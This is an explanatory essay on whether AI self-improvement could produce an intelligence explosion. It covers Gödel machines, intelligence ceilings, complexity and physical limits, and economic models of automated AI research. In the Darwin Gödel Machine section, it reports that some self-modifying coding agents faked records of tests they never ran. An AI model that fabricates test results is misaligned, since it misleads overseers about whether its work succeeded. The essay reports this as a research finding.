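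In a cleaner test, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of simulated planets moving around a sun, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, but its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity. The model had learned the shapes of orbits, as Johannes Kepler did, but not the simpler law of gravity that produces them.

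However, this may be a weakness of one design and not of every learning machine. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates the same failure and finds that the assumptions built into a transformer affect whether it learns Kepler's account of the planets or Newton's.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues more generally from the history of physics. In 1900 classical theory gave absurd predictions for the ultraviolet light from hot objects. Max Planck fixed this by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts, *E* = *hν*. According to the paper, neither the data nor the existing rules could supply that assumption, and Planck adopted it because the alternative was physically unacceptable. Some researchers add that only a mind with a body can come up with such hypotheses. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) questions whether every new hypothesis needs continuous contact with the physical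 world, and notes that language models already train on text written by people with bodies.

Planck's assumption did not follow logically from the data, but it is only a few symbols long. Solomonoff's predictor would have given it some weight from the start and raised that weight when the measurements came in. So if an abstraction barrier exists, it must come from how real machines search for ideas, and a better search method could lower it. Nobody has shown how much computation that would take.

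### Proving changes or testing them

A machine that rewrites itself also needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a strict solution, the *Gödel machine*. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and goal. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now leads to a higher expected score than continuing to search. If the axioms are true, every change it makes meets that standard, though a change may still turn out badly.

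This guarantee is very hard to obtain. To prove that a new network will translate French better, the machine would need axioms that describe how people use French, and nobody can write those. Legg's result also means that some excellent designs have no proof. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent mathematical system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine can't straightforwardly prove that it should trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. Yampolskiy considers this kind of search for provable improvements infeasible in practice.

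Programs that instead tested their changes had a poor record for decades. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) explains that AI researchers came to call unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy" because learning programs kept making early progress and then stalling. The best-known examples were AM and Eurisko, which Lenat wrote before he started Cyc. Hall did not think these failures ruled out unlimited self-improvement, because evolution did not stall at single-celled life, and the scientific community keeps learning although each of its members is limited.

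The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, went much further by relying on a language model. Its coding agents all use the same model, but each has its own code for using tools and organising its work. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it change its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it still works. Weaker versions can stay too, because they sometimes lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the best agents had improved greatly.

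| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, repairing faults in real software | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, programming in several languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Nobody had to prove these changes would help. But testing rewards whatever raises the score, and some versions faked records of tests they had never run.

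These results are compatible with the complexity bound. The language model, starting code, tasks and some random choices determined the final agents, so most of the information was there from the beginning, and the system used computation to find better ways of applying it. The system never changed the language model's parameters, which limited how far the agents could improve. To get past that limit, they would have had to train a better model, and testing one such change can take far more computation than running a set of programming tasks.

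## Whether intelligence has a ceiling and on what scale it is measured

A machine must stop improving once no better successor is possible, however well it can test its successors. The Legg–Hutter measure has such a limit, because every score lies between 0 and 1 and AIXI has the highest score of any agent. Hutter admits that, taken at face value, this limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible. He then tests this conclusion by considering two imaginary worlds and the real one.

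### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the open world

In the first world, the inhabitants play only tic-tac-toe. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so they can easily learn the best move in each one. After that, nobody can play more intelligently, however fast their computers become. Yampolskiy makes the same point about checkers, which has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. A Canadian team finished solving checkers in 2007, after 18 years, and its program can never lose.

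In the second world, the inhabitants only play chess. A perfect strategy exists here too, because a program could search every line of play to the end. But chess has about 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, and the supercomputer LineShine would need about seven billion billion years to examine them all at one position per operation. Programs can therefore get closer to the ceiling without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

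Our world, the third case, is far richer than chess, perhaps without limit. Hutter thinks intelligence might have no upper limit here, but he does not assume so, because his own measure covers every computable environment and still has a maximum, AIXI. No real machine can equal AIXI, because it is incomputable, but machines could keep getting closer in ever smaller steps. Among agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny lead could still decide which ones survive, as a split second decides a race. Hutter calls this analogy weak and leaves the question open.

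### One machine on three scales

In Hutter's chess world, whether progress looks like a singularity also depends on the scale. If a perfect program has intelligence *I* = 1, steady progress towards it appears as growth to infinity when the inhabitants report 1/(1 − *I*) instead of *I*. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real intelligence explosion. He prefers the original scale because a program that scores 0.001 higher on it than another seems only a tiny bit more intelligent.

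That intuition is less convincing near the top of the scale. If *I* is the share of games a program does not lose, then 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of games it plays per loss. An improvement from 0.998 to 0.999 looks negligible on the first scale, but it doubles the number of games per loss from 500 to 1,000. A driverless-car company would care about the second scale, which corresponds to trips per crash.

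In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh adds that exponential growth in intelligence is only linear on a logarithmic scale. The table applies both kinds of rescaling to a machine whose score *S* doubles every year. The last column reverses Hutter's formula.

| Year | *S* | log<sub>2</sub> *S* | 1 − 1/*S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
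| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

The machine's intelligence explodes, rises steadily or levels off, depending on which column's scale is used. All three scales rank machines in the same order, so knowing which machine is more intelligent does not help anyone choose a scale.

This also weakens the argument from the Legg–Hutter measure. AIXI ranks highest on any scale that preserves the order of agents' scores. But computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score but never reach it, so if each agent's new score is 1 divided by its distance from AIXI's original score, the new scores have no upper limit.

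### Claims that do not depend on the scale

A forecast that intelligence will double every year, or become infinite in 2036, means little until the forecaster names a unit. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities will grow linearly or exponentially, but no one can answer that question without first deciding how to measure them.

Claims about outcomes, times and costs do not have this problem. For example, a forecast can say that a machine will prove a certain theorem by 2030, that a new program will beat the old one in 90% of games, or that the cost of a fixed job will fall by three quarters each year. Yudkowsky's early argument about ever faster doublings also avoids the problem because it concerned operations per second, though the same argument about doublings of intelligence would not. An intelligence explosion is therefore easiest to discuss as a rapid change in what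 machines can do, how long they take and what it costs. A ceiling then means that some result cannot get any better or cheaper.

### How far below the ceiling people are

Hutter cannot say where people stand on his scale. They might be so far down that machines could improve explosively before reaching the top. Or they might be close to the top, in which case machines with enormous computing power but similar senses and limbs would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. He supports the second possibility by noting that behaviour people once called irrational often makes sense given the person's goals. He doubts that people are near the top but does not rule it out. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are near a limit, and little reason to think that the limit must be far above them.

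Elo ratings give a rough estimate of how far the ceiling in chess is above the best person. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares it with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. At that difference, Komodo should score 94% against Carlsen at his best, counting a draw as half a win. Programs have improved since, so the ceiling is probably at least 500 points above the best person. The comparison is rough because programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

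The chess programs themselves may be close to the ceiling, because they often draw against each other. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost six games and drew 839. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player cannot get far ahead of an opponent who rarely makes a losing mistake. A perfect player that won 10% of the games and drew the rest would lead by only 35 Elo points. But the draws could also mean that both programs overlook the same winning chances.

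People turned out to be much further from the ceiling in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that experts had worked on for decades, and announced their proofs on the same day. The conjecture implies that the work needed to calculate the permanent of a table of numbers, using only additions and multiplications, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes it as a warm-up for one of the hardest open problems in the field, and nobody knows how much further machines could go.

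On other tasks, better thinking can improve results only a little. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the measurements keep growing. If they double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown a hundredfold, the forecast lasts about 13 days. Instruments ten times as precise would extend it by less than a week. Thinking longer about the same measurements would not extend it at all once the forecaster's model was correct. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest details grow even faster, which would limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks however good the instruments were.

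Gwern answers that an intelligent agent can change the problem. He quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Nobody controls the weather yet, but a machine that can't predict a storm next month could still design roofs that withstand it.

### Physical limits

Physics limits computation in at least two ways. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so a computer that uses one megawatt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> bits per second. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid this limit. In 1962 Hans Bremermann proposed that each kilogram of matter can process at most *c*<sup>2</sup>/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>,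 bits per second, where *c* is the speed of light and *h* is Planck's constant.

If each of LineShine's 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second counts as 100 bits, a kilogram of matter at Bremermann's limit would be about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> times as fast as LineShine. If hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year, as it has recently, closing that gap would take about 170 years. Nobody knows how to build anything close to such a computer, so engineering problems will probably stop progress much earlier.

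The choice of scale matters here too, because a factor of 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> is only about 99 doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of ability, as it roughly does in chess, physical limits allow about 99 equal steps.

Once computers are as efficient as possible, a society can gain processing power only by turning more matter into computers. Hutter notes that the society cannot expand faster than light. The volume it can reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time, so each doubling eventually takes longer than the last. Neither exponential nor hyperbolic growth in computing can continue forever, although either could last long enough to transform the world.

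### Hard problems

Some problems become much harder as they get bigger. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. With three billion users, there are more than 10<sup>2,200</sup> groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. In its general form, this problem is equivalent to tens of thousands of others, including finding the shortest route through a list of cities. A fast method for any of them would give fast methods for all.

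The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists, and it was still open in early December 2026. Most experts think there is none. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels that a proof of this "is not far", while Computational Complexity advises readers not to expect one from AI soon.

Walsh argues that even exponential progress is not enough to overcome such problems. If a problem with *n* variables takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, a decade of tenfold annual growth in effective compute lets a machine handle only 33 more variables. Other problems, such as deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, have no general solution, however fast the machine. Yampolskiy concludes that, if P and NP differ, machines will only be able to approximate solutions to some problems, and that better approximations will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence.

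Gwern replies that these limits usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and that real contests rarely depend on such answers. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 points. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Better search methods contributed a great deal to these results, which counts against Yampolskiy's claim about hardware.

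The second result also shows how little can be gained near a ceiling. If a company spent a billion dollars on fuel for such a route, a perfect planner would save it at most about $474,000.

Where there is more room for improvement, a small advantage can have large effects. Gwern points out that a shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a lot by eliminating the last 1 or 2% of waste. Small advantages also accumulate over repeated games. He calculates that a chess program with Komodo's 94% expected score against Carlsen would beat him in about 99.8% of five-game matches. This treats the expected score as the chance of winning each game, but allowing for draws would make an upset even less likely. Human abilities also vary within a narrow range. Most people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards, yet differences of this size go along with very different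 careers.

Gwern is right about contests, because all competitors face the same hard problem and the winner only needs a better approximation than the others. His reply is weaker where an approximation is worthless. For example, an almost correct key does not open an encrypted file. But he notes that even then, intelligence agencies often steal the key or tamper with the computer instead of breaking the code.

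Some supposed limits are also mistaken. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, in the worst case, it takes exponential time to find out whether a logical formula can be satisfied by setting each of its variables to true or false (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. But Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store such a formula, so the refutation has no practical effect.

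### The cost of multiplying matrices

A month later, OpenAI proved that a different limit, on how fast matrices can be multiplied, is real. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>, and later work slowly lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries, and Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that 2 was the true value.

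In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof did not construct the algorithms, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon supplied an explicit one. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that the exponent cannot be lower. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. Anyone with a faster method could use it to shrink certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would eventually make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows.

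The new limit also holds for matrices of any particular size. Any method built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions needs at least *n*<sup>2.25</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions. The table applies this limit to two matrices, each with a million rows and a million columns.

| Method or limit | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Usual method | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Strassen's method | About 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
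| Proven minimum, including divisions | About 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

This ceiling comes from the minimum amount of computation required, so it does not depend on how anyone measures intelligence. No machine can reduce that minimum by being more intelligent, though a faster processor could finish sooner.

The exponent of matrix multiplication matters to forecasts because neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, an ideal method could reduce the number of multiplications at most 2,000-fold compared with the usual method. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a reduction of that size equals about seven years of progress. Maier expects no change in practical computing, since the exponent describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, not how fast a program runs.

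The limit applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, so a designer could avoid it by accepting approximate answers, using matrices that are mostly zeros or inventing a network that needs fewer multiplications. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) adds that nobody has proved a similar limit for circuits that work directly on bits.

Within a month, experts turned out to be wrong about limits in both directions. Many had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was false, and many had expected almost no obstacle to multiplying matrices quickly, but there was one. Forecasters should not rely heavily on a ceiling, or on the absence of one, until someone has proved it.

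## Whether gains in intelligence speed up the next gains

Machines far below any limit on intelligence might still not cause an intelligence explosion if each improvement made the next one much harder to find. Good assumed that better machines would keep designing better machines. Chalmers made this assumption an explicit premise that people can accept or reject.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

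1. There will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities, as a war or a ban on research might.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a physical machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

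The second premise requires a method of building AI that engineers can extend. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers remarks that people would not have genius children by getting better at it. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent either. Machine learning is more promising because developers can improve the learning method or train for longer, and AI companies have been doing both for years.

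The third premise depends on Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no successor is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first machine.

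The thesis would also fail if intelligence had a nearby ceiling, or if more intelligent systems were no better at design. Chalmers admits that the argument may work for one measure of intelligence and fail for the logarithm of that measure. However, the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, and only until that type reaches AI++.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps machines build successors with more of it. That ability would then grow explosively, but other abilities would rise with it only if they depended on or correlated with it. He finds such a link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

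### Three kinds of return

Yudkowsky treats the problem as one of investment. A machine uses its intelligence to improve itself, and the outcome depends on how much further improvement this makes possible. He borrows the symbol *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to.

| *k* | Outcome | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle: machines improve a little and stall | Many problems need exponentially more computation for each equal gain |
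| Slightly above 1 | Combustion: economic growth gradually speeds up | People have long reinvested their discoveries, and growth has been roughly exponential |
| Well above 1 | Explosion: one system improves faster than anyone can react | People could not use their discoveries to redesign their own brains, but a machine could |

Self-improvement fizzles when the return on work is logarithmic. Suppose *w* units of work give a machine a gain of log(*w*), and in each later round it can do *w* units plus the gain from the round before. Its gains are then log(*w*), log(*w* + log(*w*)), log(*w* + log(*w* + log(*w*))) and so on. If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithms are to base 2, these are 9.966, 9.980 and 9.980, so reinvesting the gains achieves almost nothing.

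However, this result depends on adding the gain to the work. Suppose instead that a machine's ability is the logarithm of all the work it has done, and each extra point of ability doubles the work it does per day. Its daily work is then proportional to its total work, so its total work grows exponentially. We therefore can't infer a fizzle from a logarithmic return without knowing how much each point of ability increases the daily work.

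The speed of growth depends on how quickly the returns arrive as well as on their size. In the first human-made reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared with a delay. Without that delay, the same *k* would have doubled the number of neutrons every tenth of a second.

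### A model of research by machines

Most recent attempts to estimate the return for AI use a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> · *R*<sup>λ</sup>

*A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets from each unit of computation, and *R* is the amount of research. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as software improves.

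With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises. But suppose AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A* and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

where *c* is a constant. The growth rate is now *c* · *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises with *A* if λ is larger than β. Economists write *r* for λ/β. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Over the long run, *r* is also the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles once.

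Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson write in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that progress accelerates whenever each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the last.

The table shows three values of *r*, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes 100 days.

| Doubling of software | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
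| First | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 135 days | 100 days | 79 days |
| Third | 181 days | 100 days | 63 days |
| Fourth | 244 days | 100 days | 50 days |
| Fifth | 328 days | 100 days | 40 days |
| All five | 988 days | 500 days | 332 days |

At *r* = 1.5, the formula reaches infinity after about 485 days. At 0.7, progress keeps slowing but never stops, and it can still be rapid at first. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve 32-fold within a year.

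The switch from human to AI researchers could also cause a large jump in *R*, whatever the value of *r*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size. OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, and an AI model might need about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than current ones.

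Progress would not speed up in proportion, because many researchers would duplicate work or wait for experiments. Eth and Davidson guess that software's doubling time might fall from about six months to one or two. An early burst of progress would therefore not show that *r* is above 1. One would have to see whether the following doublings got shorter or longer.

### Estimates from past research

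In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled more than twenty times in that period, while research effort doubled about four times, so *r* was about 5. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find without ruling out an explosion, because *r* can still be well above 1. For the American economy as a whole, however, the paper's figures imply an *r* of only about 0.3.

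The estimates for software, which Forethought takes from Epoch AI, mostly lie between these two.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| American economy | About 0.3 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical formulas can be satisfied | 3.5 |
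| Graphics processors | About 5 |

The figure for image recognition could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson think it leaves out entirely new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training, and that each omission might double *r*. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4, which they then reduce to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress may have depended on growing computing power. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move an estimate across the threshold.

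Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates for three areas of AI research. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the areas the 90% range extends below 1. Chan and colleagues average the central values, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the formula reaches infinity two months after that.

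An average λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas one would expect more people to get in each other's way. Computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, so the estimates probably attribute to researchers some progress that was due to better hardware. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make *r* look too high. The estimates also use the number of people who published papers as the number of researchers, and they measure how efficiently AI models train, while the model above depends on how efficiently they run.

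### Thorstad's and Chollet's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim that growth will keep accelerating is extraordinary and needs equally strong evidence. He expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find, some parts of any process hold up the rest, and physics limits computers. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues also consider sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

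The estimates of *r* are the most direct evidence on whether the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would prevent an explosion. It would do so only if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and most of the software estimates suggest that they don't. The argument that gains are only linear depends on the scale used, since a linear rise in chess ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

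Physical limits must eventually bring *r* below 1, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits just above the level of the first automated researchers. People are probably only the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because past data provide little evidence about what will be scarce once AI researchers are plentiful.

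In his 2017 essay, Chollet makes a related argument about science, which he regards as the closest thing we have to a self-improving system because scientists use its discoveries to make new ones. He judges that physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, even though the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years and their computers kept getting faster. He concludes that self-improving systems tend to progress linearly.

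In his reply of the same year, Yudkowsky largely accepted this description of recent science. He blamed human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hinder a single machine. Elsewhere he argues that science is a poor comparison because its gains never went into larger or faster brains. But scientists gained better tools and far more colleagues, and both should have helped if the returns were high.

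The low *r* for the American economy supports Chollet's argument. If AI research had an *r* of 0.3, each doubling of software would take about five times as long as the last, and full automation would produce little more than an early burst. But the direct estimates for AI are much higher, and they deserve more weight than a comparison with physics, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress in physics.

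### Experiments, data and people

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computation. If the AI workforce grows a thousandfold on the same hardware, each member can run only about a thousandth as many experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace research computation. Its basic model suggests that it can. A second model, which accounts for the size of the leading AI models, suggests that the two are complements.

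The answers differ because the largest models keep growing. Suppose a company's computing power and the computation needed to train a leading model both grow tenfold. The company can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size, but only as many full-sized ones as before. If only full-sized experiments are informative, extra researchers will soon lack the computing power to test their ideas.

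Small experiments are sometimes enough to predict how larger models will behave. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the benefit of new algorithms depends heavily on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the Gundlach team's figures as about 1.5-fold improvement a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

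Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this matters. Let a model's capability be min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training computation. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further has no effect. Automated researchers on fixed hardware could then find excellent algorithms that they could not use. Researchers may also have found algorithms suited to large models because their computing power kept growing, and might have found different ones if it had not.

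Tasks that only people can do are another constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement each other, and distinguishes AI that becomes cheaper to run from AI that can do more of the tasks. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks and all human researchers move to those, even unlimited AI labour on the other tasks can raise output at most 100-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and at most tenfold with an elasticity near zero. Only AI that takes over more of the human tasks can raise these limits. The model leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments.

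One part of the software can limit the gains from improving another in the same way. If two processes each account for half the cost of running a model, making one of them free only doubles the model's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to measure, and further progress then has to wait until the other parts improve.

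Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own practice material to fill the gap, but mainly in fields where computers can check the answers.

The earlier accounts of intelligence are therefore relevant to the speed of an intelligence explosion. Processing power determines how many AI researchers can run, and knowledge determines how good their ideas are. Efficient learners need fewer experiments to test those ideas. If these inputs are complements, the scarcest one limits progress, and a large gain in the others changes little.

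But AI can also make scarce inputs more plentiful. Better models earn more money, which buys more computers and data. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and colleagues analyse networks of such feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues show that in a simple version, the strengths of the loops can be added together. Loops with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 would each die out alone, but progress would accelerate if both operated, because the total exceeds 1. The loop through computers is much slower, because factories and data centres take years to build.

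Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are scaling up existing methods, inventing new ones, and combining many AI agents into large collectives. Progress could occur on all four at once, so weak recursive improvement would not rule out superintelligence.

### How long each round takes

The equation for *A* assumes that every small gain immediately helps produce the next. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that real gains come in rounds. Someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can improve its successor. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

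If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, such as a month, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, even if the gains grow enormously from one round to the next. But if each round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and capability becomes infinite even if every round adds the same small amount. A singularity therefore depends on shrinking the time between gains, just as the delayed neutrons determined how fast the chain reaction in the Chicago reactor could grow.

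Training a leading model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Ord accepts that some improvements, such as changes to the software around a model, take only seconds, but he expects these to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

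He thinks progress would probably go through several phases. Automation would first shorten the rounds, making growth faster than exponential. Once the rounds could not get much shorter, growth would become exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, progress would level off near some ceiling. The middle phase could still transform the world in a short time.

Ord also argues that the usual model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because it assumes that AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards the labour explosion as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

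### How strong the loop is now

Full automation has not happened yet, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's mix of people and AI is enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency. To keep the loop going, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore at least double research productivity, an increase they put at about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Even if this is right, productivity rose only about 9% per point, or doubled every eight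 points, which was too little to keep the loop going.

This conclusion depends heavily on the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still triples, doubling it produces about 2.1 doublings of efficiency, or more than nine points. Productivity would then have to double only every nine points, and the reported gains would be enough. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the fourfold figure is probably too high. On the other hand, the newest models may bring larger gains than the average since 2025 suggests.

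Cunningham and colleagues add that acceleration might be limited to narrow skills. AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms while improving more slowly at work that is harder to check, so AI research might accelerate well before the economy does.

### Measurements from late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons at first doubled roughly every seven months, but have doubled about every three months since 2024. If that pace continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person several months. Progress on these tasks has clearly accelerated, but companies were also spending much more on computers and staff. We can't tell from the trend how much of the acceleration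 came from AI doing research, so we can't use it to calculate *r*. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that a model was perfectly reliable on tasks of this kind.

OpenAI now relies much more on AI in its research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from the company that the share of its research computing used to run AI models that write code for it had grown 100-fold in six months. Yet Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's model GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Neither finding shows how much faster research became, or whether the next improvement will be harder to find.

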